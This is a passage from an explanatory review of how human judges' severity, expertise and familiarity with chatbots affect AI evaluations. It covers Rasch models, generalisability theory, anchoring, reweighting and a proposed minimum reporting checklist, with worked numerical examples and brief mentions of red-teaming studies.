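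Weidinger and colleagues describe this as greater sensitivity, but there is no answer key, so members of the group might simply have had a lower threshold for calling something hateful. The written reasons suggest that the two groups noticed different things. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to stereotypes that sounded positive, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. If so, replacing one group with the other would change which harms the exercise reported as well as how many.

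In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked only with people who had experienced the prejudice they were testing for. The 20 participants had studied at South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose students and graduates often face assumptions that they are less able. Many tested for prejudice they had met or worried about in daily life. One private tutor had heard that parents in some areas wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor tested whether a chatbot would express the same attitude, which someone without that experience might not have thought to do.

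The participants made 82 attempts and judged their own results, rating 52 (63%) successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. But there was no comparison group, and most participants chose which chatbot to attack. People who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes (r = .49), which could mean that they were better at provoking prejudice or that they recognised it in replies others would have accepted. Having outsiders and other members of the group judge the same 82 conversations would help separate these explanations.

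## How can the effect of the judges be separated from the quality of the system?

Having several people judge the same conversations helps separate the judges' effect from the system's, because only the judges vary. Examination boards have worked on this kind of problem for decades, since an essay's mark depends partly on who marks it, and AI evaluators can borrow their methods.

### Adding up the influences on a verdict

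The simplest model assigns a number to each influence on a verdict and adds the numbers. Percentages are awkward to add, because a judge who usually says "human" 10 percentage points less often than other judges can't do so for a system that the others call human only 5% of the time. The model therefore uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of the verdict. A 50% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0, 73% to about 1, and 27% to about −1.

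For the verdict "human" in a Turing test, the model is

log-odds = system quality − item difficulty − judge severity − period strictness.

Quality here means how human the system seems. Difficulty is how hard it is to seem human on a given topic or question. Severity is how reluctant one judge is to say "human", and period strictness is how much more reluctant judges in general have become by the date of the judgment. If quality is 1.0, difficulty 0.5, severity 0.3 and period strictness 0.2, the log-odds are 0 and the judge says "human" half the time. A judge with a severity of 1.3 would say "human" 27% of the time.

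Expertise changes both a judge's severity, which corresponds to the criterion, c, and their skill, d′, which needs a separate term in the model. If an evaluation has no human-made items, severe judges and skilled judges look the same in the data.

Without the period term, this model is the basic form of many-facet Rasch measurement, which John Linacre set out in 1989. It extends a model by Georg Rasch that had terms only for the test taker and the question. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes defines a facet as anything in the measurement situation that is assumed to affect scores systematically. Raters and the time of testing are both examples, so the period term fits the same framework.

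For ratings on a scale, the model predicts the log-odds of each score compared with the score just below it, subtracting a threshold for that step. Some versions give each judge their own thresholds, which can reveal a judge who avoids the ends of the scale.

Agreement statistics such as κ can't replace these terms, because they don't adjust scores for a harsh rater, as Niu, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*.

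Adjusting for differences between raters can change which system ranks first. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed 6,312 ratings from 15 trained raters of news summaries, most of which were written by AI models. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. Harsh raters had scored at least one of those two models.

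However, the new order is uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a version of the model that included all the systems as a facet, so they fitted it to each system separately. Adding 1 to every quality and severity estimate leaves the predictions unchanged, so separate fits share a zero point only if the analyst fixes one for all of them. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

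### Which judgments have to overlap?

If one judge gives a system low scores and nobody else judges it, an analyst can't tell whether the judge is harsh or the system is bad. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) shows how little overlap is needed to separate the two. In its example, 12 judges can mark three essays by each of 32 examinees. Having every judge mark every essay takes 1,152 ratings, while a rotating plan takes 180 and a minimal plan takes only 96, one for each essay.

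The minimal plan works because each examinee's three essays go to three different judges and each judge marks essays by eight examinees, so chains of shared examinees connect all the judges. However, the plan uses only a twelfth of the ratings, which makes the margins of error roughly three and a half times as wide.

If an evaluator can get only one rating for most items, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that all the raters also score one common set of items. This produced smaller errors than the other designs they tested in which raters shared only some items, but larger errors than having every item rated twice.

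More data doesn't help if the panels aren't linked by shared judges or by people they both rated. Suppose one panel rates only boys and another rates only girls. A higher average for the girls could mean that they did better or that their panel was kinder, however many children each panel rates. Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing test has a similar problem, because each pool of interrogators questioned only witnesses from its own pool.

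Linacre suggests swapping some judges between panels while the ratings are being collected. If no judges were swapped, the analyst can only assume afterwards that something was equal, such as the average ability of two groups formed at random.

| Term | What the data must contain |
|---|---|
| System quality | Several systems, linked through shared judges |
| Item difficulty | The same questions or tasks given to several systems |
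| Judge severity | An identifier for each judge, and judges linked through shared systems or outputs |
| Judge skill | Human-made as well as machine-made items, and many verdicts from each judge |
| Period strictness | An unchanged system or output, judged in every period |

Arena's visitors write their own questions and many vote only a few times, so their votes are poorly suited to estimating difficulty and severity. But both systems in a comparison answer the same question for the same judge at the same moment. Subtracting one system's log-odds from the other's therefore cancels difficulty, severity and strictness and leaves only the difference in quality, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. A relative verdict can thus stay the same when a judge's severity changes, as long as the judge is equally severe towards both systems.

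### A new reviewer who hid an improvement

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, working paper, October 2026) shows what can happen when the judges of a working product change. The product is an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment company micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, using a checklist of nine areas such as latency, freezes and conversation structure. The nine scores were averaged into an index.

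Reviewer A scored every batch and was the only reviewer until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and took roughly half of each batch. In the nine batches they shared, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. An interview's batch explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

Each reviewer's severity shifts a batch's average in proportion to the share of interviews that reviewer scored. In the 10 August batch, reviewer B scored 112 of 260 interviews, or 43%, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the adjusted score rose by 0.53 standard deviations, while the raw trend was flat.

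Reviewer A's scores alone also rose, by 0.124 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 in the adjusted data. This strongly supports the result, because one person's scores need no correction for a change of reviewers.

B was stricter about some things than others. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations for latency, where reviewers must decide how long a pause is too long, and 0.13 for conversation structure. B also reported fewer critical failures than A. A single severity score for B would therefore have misled the company about which areas needed work.

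The study can't rule out that A and B both became more lenient over the five months. Scoring some of the March recordings again in August would have tested this. The mix of applicants also changed, with software jobs rising from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May. Applicants' support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is some outside evidence of improvement. But newer applicants may also have differed in how readily they complained.

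### Would other judges have given the same result?

A Rasch model adjusts scores for the judges who took part. Generalisability theory instead estimates how far a score would hold under other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable, such as a new set of judges from the same pool. It does this by dividing the variation in scores into components.

Suppose n judges each score every system once. The error variances are then

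relative error = V(system × judge) / n

absolute error = [V(judge) + V(system × judge)] / n.

V(judge) is how much judges vary in overall severity. V(system × judge) is how much they vary in which systems they favour, together with any leftover noise. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains that relative error includes only the components that can change the systems' order, while absolute error also includes those that move all the scores up or down.

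With invented values of 0.3 for V(judge) and 0.7 for V(system × judge), ten judges give a relative error variance of 0.07 and an absolute error variance of 0.10. With forty judges, both are a quarter as large. If each system had its own judges, differences in the judges' severity would also affect the comparison between systems, so the relative error variance would include V(judge) too.

Researchers usually estimate the variance components in one study and then use them to plan others. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did this for school essays, but it had only two human raters, too few to provide much information about how much raters in general vary.

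The theory treats the judges as a sample from a larger group, so it can't be used to draw conclusions about people outside that group. If all the judges are chatbot enthusiasts, it can predict only how other enthusiasts would judge the system. It also estimates how much a score might change but doesn't correct the score.

### Anchoring

Because an anchor system stays the same, any change in its score gives an estimate of how the judges have changed. An evaluator can then remove that change from other systems' scores.

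Suppose interrogators judged an old system to be human 40% of the time in 2024. In 2026, new interrogators from the same kind of pool judge it to be human only 30% of the time, and they judge a new system to be human 45% of the time. How often would the 2024 interrogators have judged the new system to be human?

| Step | Percentage | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Old system in 2024 | 40% | ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.405 |
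| Old system in 2026 | 30% | ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.847 |
| Change in the judges | | −0.847 − (−0.405) = −0.442 |
| New system in 2026 | 45% | ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.201 |
| New system with the change removed | 56% | −0.201 + 0.442 = 0.241 |

The last step turns log-odds back into a percentage with 1 / (1 + e^−0.241), which is 56%.

This correction matters when comparing the new system with one that is no longer available. If a withdrawn system scored 50% in 2024, the new system's 45% in 2026 looks worse, but its corrected score of 56% is better. Comparing the new system with the old one doesn't require the correction, because the same interrogators judged both in 2026.

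Adding back the lost 10 percentage points would have given 55%, almost the same answer. But for a system that scored 95%, adding 10 points would give an impossible 105%, while the log-odds method gives about 97%.

The correction adds uncertainty. If each of the three percentages comes from 200 independent verdicts, the new system's uncorrected score has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The corrected score's margin is about 12 points, giving a range of 44% to 68%, because it also includes the sampling errors of both anchor scores. Collecting more verdicts in 2026 would help only partly, since nobody can collect more from 2024.

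For reading tasks, the ideal way to keep an anchor the same is to save its answers. Chen and colleagues recommend fixed pairs of questions and answers because even an unchanged model will be asked new questions. An interactive Turing test, however, needs a system that still runs. A company can withdraw its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, so a model that evaluators can download and keep is safer. In a three-party test, a change in who the human witnesses are can also alter the anchor's score.

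### Did the judges change equally towards every system?

The 56% is right only if the judges' change towards the old system also applies to the new one. Testing this requires several anchors.

Suppose another old system was judged human 60% of the time in 2024 and 58% in 2026, so its log-odds fell by only 0.083. Using that system as the anchor would put the new system at 47% instead of 56%. With 200 verdicts behind each percentage, the difference between the two anchors' changes is not statistically significant (z = 1.2). With 1,000 verdicts each, it would be (z = 2.7). An evaluator with little data could therefore find no evidence against the assumption even if the resulting estimate was wrong by several percentage points.

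A stricter test is to leave out one anchor at a time and predict its change from the others. When Chen and colleagues did this with Arena's "both are bad" votes, most of the drift disappeared, but four of the 18 models still had a significant trend of their own. Using only one anchor also adds its random variation to every corrected score, which was a problem in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where only one idea was repeated.

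If the anchors really change by different amounts, no single correction can be right for every system. The model then needs a judge-by-system interaction, a term for how much harsher or kinder a judge is towards one system than their general severity predicts.

Measuring the gap between two groups of judges on one set of AI texts and applying it to another set can produce a large error. In the fine-tuning experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, general readers favored the AI more than trained writers did, by 1.3 in log-odds on the prompted texts but by only 0.5 on the fine-tuned ones. Applying the 1.3 gap to the trained writers' verdicts on the fine-tuned texts would predict that general readers choose the AI 84% of the time, but they chose it 70% of the time.

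AI judges show the same problem. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech. They fixed the comments' scores at values estimated from human annotators to put the models' severity on the human scale. All nine models were more likely than the median person to mark comments as hateful.

Correcting each model for its overall severity would not have been enough, because severity also depended on which group a comment attacked. When Sachdeva and Boudol added an interaction between model and group, 82 of the 126 combinations were significant. All nine models were especially ready to mark comments about Muslims as hateful, but they were generally less ready to mark comments about gay people that way. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the models significantly more severe, so an anchor is useful only if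 the rest of the test stays the same.

More flexible models can let a judge's severity vary. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the usual assumptions that severity is the same for every subject and doesn't depend on the order in which a judge sees them. But estimating each extra term requires more verdicts per judge, and four verdicts from an interrogator are too few to estimate many terms. Evaluators can more realistically estimate how severity varies between subjects for groups of judges, such as frequent and infrequent users of chatbots.

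Interactions are a particular danger with a very old anchor such as ELIZA. Suppose interrogators spend two years learning the habits of current chatbots. They get better at catching new systems, but not at catching ELIZA, whose faults are different and were already obvious. ELIZA's score stays the same, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that the judges haven't changed.

The correction could even change scores in the wrong direction. As people get used to polite, fluent chatbots, more of them may mistake ELIZA for a human because it is neither polite nor fluent. If ELIZA's score rose from 20% to 25%, the correction would lower the new system's score from 45% to 38%, as if the interrogators had become easier to fool, although they had become more skilled.

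Recent anchors are more likely to depend on the same skills as the new systems. An evaluator can replace older anchors gradually, for example by using one anchor to link 2024 to 2025 and a newer one to link 2025 to 2026. But each link adds error. If each has a standard error of 0.21 in log-odds, as the old system's change does with 200 verdicts a year, two links together have a standard error of 0.30.

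### Reweighting to a stated population

Sometimes the judges haven't changed, but the panel has the wrong mix of people. If the evaluator knows each judge's group, reweighting can estimate what a different mix would have said:

reweighted score = sum of (group's share of the population × group's score).

Suppose 70% of a panel's judges use chatbots often, and they judge a system human 20% of the time. The other 30% rarely use chatbots and judge it human 50% of the time. The panel's score is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%. If frequent users make up only 30% of the population the evaluator cares about, the score for that population is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41%.

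Reweighting uses each group's score for each system, so it works even if the gap between groups varies from system to system. But the 41% depends mostly on the 60 judges who rarely use chatbots. With one verdict from each judge, reweighting increases the margin of error from about 6 points to 9. If the panel had no such judges, reweighting couldn't make up for their absence. It also assumes that the infrequent users who volunteered are like those who didn't.

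The biggest weakness is the measure of familiarity. If three in ten judges in each group put themselves in the wrong group, the self-declared frequent users would score about 25% and the rest 35%. Even with the correct population shares, reweighting would then give 32% instead of 41%, removing only a quarter of the error. The evaluator could not tell from the result that the rest of the error remained.

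Self-reported chatbot use may be an even worse measure, since it made little difference to accuracy in most of the larger samples. Weighting on it would hardly change the score, even if the panel had far too many or too few people like Russell's five skilled readers. A question about editing machine-written prose, or a short test on texts whose source the evaluator knows, might work better. The population figures would need to come from the same question or test, given at about the same time.

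### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | What it can identify | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch model | How severe each judge is | Judge identifiers and overlapping assignments | All the judges change together, or they favour particular systems |
| Generalisability study | How much a score would vary with other judges from the same pool | Several judges for every system, at least in a pilot | The people of interest are outside the pool |
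| Anchoring | How judges differ between periods or pools | Fresh verdicts on old systems, and keeping those systems available | The judges changed more towards some systems than others |
| Reweighting | What a different mix of known groups would have said | A measure of every judge, and population figures | The measure is poor, or a group is missing or unrepresentative |

Rasch models and generalisability studies mainly require planning, because assigning overlapping judges can take little extra work if the evaluator does it from the start. Anchoring takes more work, since half of the 2026 verdicts in the worked example go to a system the evaluator has already tested. The difficult part of reweighting is finding a good measure.

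Evaluators also need to know why an anchor's score changed before they combine these methods. Suppose that in both years, frequent chatbot users judge the old system human 20% of the time and everyone else does so 50% of the time. If frequent users rise from a third of the judges to two-thirds, the old system's score falls from 40% to 30%, as in the worked example, although neither group has changed its standards. Reweighting the 2026 verdicts to the 2024 mix of judges would remove the whole effect. An evaluator who then added the anchor's 0.442 would correct for the same change twice.

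## Which judges should an evaluation use, and what should it say about them?

Before evaluators can reweight a score, they have to decide whose verdicts it should represent. That depends on what they want to know, and a panel that suits one question can be useless for another. Suppose a bank worries about scam emails written by a language model. It might ask how many of its customers would fall for one, or whether anyone at all could tell one from an email by the bank's staff. If it also wants the same model to answer customers' questions about mortgages, it needs to know whether the answers are right.

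### How many people would be deceived?

To estimate how many customers would be deceived, the bank should test a sample of its customers, including the ones who rarely go online. Workers from a paid-study website would be easier to recruit, but they probably spend more time at a computer than the average customer.

The customers should also receive the emails as they normally would. Most detection studies tell people that a machine wrote some of the texts, which puts them on guard. Ramos lists an experiment with 21 women who chatted with a partner that could be a person or an AI. Accuracy was 85% among those who knew beforehand that the partner might be an AI, and 52% among those who didn't. The sample is tiny, but a bank that warned its customers before the test would probably underestimate the danger.

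The same reasoning applies to preference, where experts are a poor substitute for users. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of methods, recommends drawing judges from as wide a population as possible when the main question is whether a text reads fluently. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) advises having language learners judge a synthetic voice that is meant for them. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) prefer large samples of readers because, in research they cite, experts' judgments predicted readers' reactions only to a limited extent.

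Results from lay samples may go out of date quickly as people get used to chatbots. The bank wants to know about its current customers, so it can record when it ran the test and repeat it, using some of the same emails each time. Switching to experts wouldn't avoid the problem, since the cues they rely on also go out of date.

### Can anyone tell the difference?

For this question, the bank needs the best judges it can find, because one person's reliable success is stronger evidence than many people's failures. It should give them time, practice and feedback.

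*Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), which draws on interviews with practitioners, reports that some hire English teachers or linguists as judges, but that it can be unclear what kind of expertise a task needs. One practitioner thought that even experts might first have to read a lot of generated text to learn how a model tends to write. Russell's best readers already had this experience.

A screening test is therefore a better guide than a job title. Some people will pass by luck, so the bank should give everyone who passes a second test with new emails and count only the results of that test.

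Expert panels are small, costly and unrepresentative. The small size matters less if each judge gives many verdicts. Someone guessing would get 54 or more out of 60 right about once in 20 billion attempts, so that score from a single judge is strong evidence that the judge wasn't guessing. Ramos also lists two expert poets who both identified an AI-generated poem. If each had to choose between two poems, two people guessing would both be right a quarter of the time, so this result would be much weaker evidence.

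An unrepresentative panel can show that somebody can tell the difference, but it misleads readers who take its accuracy for the public's. The cost of experts is a harder objection to answer, partly because organisers seldom publish it. In the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers but not what their subject experts cost.

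Evaluators face the same choice when they recruit red-teamers. Skilled attackers can show whether anyone can break a safeguard, while ordinary users can show how often people like them get a harmful reply. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking whether a red team's resources match those of a real adversary. In the exercises they reviewed, crowd workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two other exercises lasted six or seven months.

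### Is the work correct?

A bank's customers can judge whether an answer about mortgages is clear, but the bank needs mortgage advisers to judge whether it is right, because most customers can't. It may want both groups, since van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence that experts notice problems that general readers miss.

Experts disagree, however, and van der Lee and colleagues relay advice to use at least three for difficult judgments. Suppose three advisers check 100 answers. All three accept 70, all three reject 10, and they split over the other 20. A majority vote might turn this into "82% correct", which hides how much is in dispute. The bank would learn more from seeing how many answers were accepted, rejected and disputed, and the advisers could then check the disputed ones against the lending rules. Some will have a definite answer there, which means an adviser made a mistake. Others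 may be matters of professional opinion, which a bigger panel wouldn't settle.

Laypeople might agree with one another more than the advisers do, but only because none of them noticed the errors.

### What does existing guidance ask for?

Several documents set out what evaluators should record about the people in a study. The most detailed is the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a form for describing a single experiment. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents its third version. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) already included a question on whether judges agreed with one another and with their own earlier verdicts. Comparing a judge's repeated verdicts could also reveal judge drift if enough time passes between them.

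*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to covering LLM familiarity. It is about experiments on how access to AI affects people's performance, so the participants usually aren't judges. But it distinguishes "AI-naive" from "AI-literate" users when explaining how to define a study's target population. It also cites interviews with 16 practitioners, who described users' changing starting points and uneven knowledge of AI as a recurring difficulty.

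| Guidance | What to record about the people | LLM familiarity? |
|---|---|---|
| van der Lee and colleagues, generated text | Number of participants, gender, nationality, age, fluency in the language, academic background | No |
| Belz and Thomson, language experiments | Number, domain expertise (yes or no), payment, recruitment, training, ties to the researchers, other known characteristics | No |
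| Cooper and colleagues, synthetic speech | Number of listeners, and enough description to show that they are qualified for the question | No |
| Feffer and colleagues, red-teaming | Criteria for inclusion, demographics, subject expertise, insiders and outsiders, incentives, time limits | No |
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | The target population, including novices or experts and AI-naive or AI-literate users | Yes |

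The gap is unsurprising in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, but harder to excuse in the later documents. Someone running an evaluation could report the judges' familiarity with LLMs under "other characteristics" on the datasheet, but only if they had thought to ask the judges about it. The datasheet's questions on evaluators and experimental design also don't cover the dates of the judging.

Guidance on human baselines has a similar gap. A baseline is the score that people get on the same test as an AI system. These people are test-takers, not judges, but someone still has to choose them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This would suit a comparison with typical educated adults, but not a claim that a system outperforms the best people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard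 for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to report any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the system.

### How often do papers describe their judges?

Two surveys of research papers show that reporting has improved since 2018, though from a low level. Van der Lee and colleagues surveyed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences, including some that did not use human judges. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer generated texts.

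| Information in the paper | 2018 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 55% | 77% |
| Any demographic information | 18% | 71% |
| Agreement between judges | 12.5% | 46% |

The surveys covered different kinds of paper, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Mei and colleagues also scored leniently, giving credit for any information at all. Even so, 65% of the papers they surveyed didn't name a recruitment platform and 71% gave no information about payment. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to meet 15 or 16 of their 20 criteria, but the median paper met seven.

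Among papers with some demographic information, half used judges whom the researchers called domain experts, and 13% used the papers' own authors. The most commonly reported details were education (48%), language (27%), gender (12%) and country of residence (9%). Familiarity with LLMs was not among them. The median number of judges was three, so one unusual judge could supply a third of the judgments.

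These omissions also affect automatic evaluation, because researchers increasingly check AI judges against human verdicts. If an AI judge's verdicts match those of three unnamed annotators, readers know almost nothing about the people whose tastes it reflects.

Human baselines are no better documented. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for AI systems that handle images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time people had.

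### A minimum report

The following eight items would let readers see whose verdicts they are looking at, and let later evaluators make a fair comparison.

| Item | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and dates | Where the judges came from, who could take part, and the months of judging | The same website supplies different people each year |
| LLM familiarity and domain expertise | Each one separately, with the exact question or test | They help with different tasks, and "expert" could mean either |
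| Practice and feedback | Examples shown, number of practice items, and whether judges learned the answers | Feedback can raise accuracy within one session |
| Incentives and time | Pay, bonuses, time limits and typical time spent | Hurried judges may miss what careful ones would see |
| Results by group | Scores and numbers of people for each group, beside the pooled score | A pooled score changes with the mix of judges |
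| Agreement within groups | Percentage agreement and κ for each group, with margins of error | Two groups with opposite tastes can look like random noise |
| An anchor | Scores for some saved items or an unchanged system, which others can use again | Later evaluators can check whether judges have changed |
| Population | The people, task, system and period to which the claim applies | Readers will otherwise apply it to everyone |

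Clark and colleagues recommend training judges with examples. This makes the entry on practice more important, because a trained panel no longer represents untrained readers, even if its members were drawn at random from them.

Agreement within groups matters because pooling the judges can hide it. Suppose half the judges are novelists, 90% of whom prefer text A, and half are general readers, 90% of whom prefer text B. Two novelists agree 82% of the time, and so do two general readers, but a novelist and a general reader agree only 18% of the time. Two judges drawn at random from a large pool therefore agree 50% of the time, the same rate as if every judge had tossed a coin.

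### Rewriting a headline

Take the invented headline "Readers cannot detect AI text, 52% accuracy". Suppose that the study behind it had 400 participants who each judged ten articles, and that the researchers had decided beforehand to report people who regularly edit machine-written prose as a separate group. A properly limited version would be:

In March 2026, 400 British adults recruited through a paid-study website each judged ten news articles, half of them written by one language model, without practice or feedback. They labelled 46% of the machine-written articles and 42% of the human-written ones as machine-written, so 52% of their answers were right. The 40 who edited machine-written prose every week were right 70% of the time, and the other 360 were right 50% of the time. The result applies to similar people who know that a machine wrote some of the articles.

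The revised sentence replaces "readers" with a particular group of volunteers and "AI text" with news articles by one model. It drops "cannot" because the study tested what people did without practice, not what they could learn to do. "Cannot" was wrong even for the pooled result. With 4,000 verdicts, the margin of error is a little under two points, so the volunteers as a whole probably did slightly better than guessing.

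If an editor has room for only one line, "Most volunteers failed to spot one model's news articles, but people who regularly edit AI text did better" fits and is much closer to the evidence.

### Costs and objections

Reporting all this takes time. Belz and Thomson admit their long form is a burden, especially the first time, but say it gets much quicker with use. Mei and colleagues fit most of the essential details of their study into one paragraph, so lack of space is a weak reason to omit them.

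Privacy is a better reason for leaving things out. If a panel consists of three heart surgeons from one city, their ages and the month of judging could identify them, and results by group could expose one surgeon's mistakes. Evaluators can use broad categories, merge very small groups and tell judges beforehand what they will publish. In red-teaming, published attacks may also help real attackers. Feffer and colleagues point out that the cost of an exercise is much safer to disclose than its successful prompts.

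Small groups also produce unreliable results. If twelve people give ten verdicts each, their combined result has a margin of error of about nine points, or more if they differ in skill. An evaluator who cares about such a group should recruit extra members and reweight the pooled score. If that is impossible, the report can give the group's result with its margin of error, as long as nobody takes "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

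The more groups an evaluator compares, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Van der Lee and colleagues describe a simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold would become 0.25%, and the chance of any false finding would fall to about 5%.

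But Cooper and colleagues warn that such corrections can make real differences harder to find. It is better to register one or two comparisons in advance, such as judges who regularly edit machine-written prose against all other judges, and to label any others exploratory. Evaluators can then publish every group's scores without treating each gap as a discovery.

Self-reported familiarity will become less informative as chatbot use spreads. If 95% of judges tick "daily", the question distinguishes only the other 5%. Rather than just counting interactions, *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recommends recording how often, how long and how intensively people use chatbots, and how that use is spread over time. It also notes that personalised chatbots adapt to their users, so two people who have used the same product for a year may have seen it behave quite differently. More detailed questions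 about usage would not capture that difference.

For detection, a short test on texts of known origin would avoid these problems. Evaluators would need to keep adding texts from current models, retain some of the old ones, and state which models the test covered. Preference ratings have no right answer to test against, so evaluators would still have to rely partly on what judges say about their own experience.
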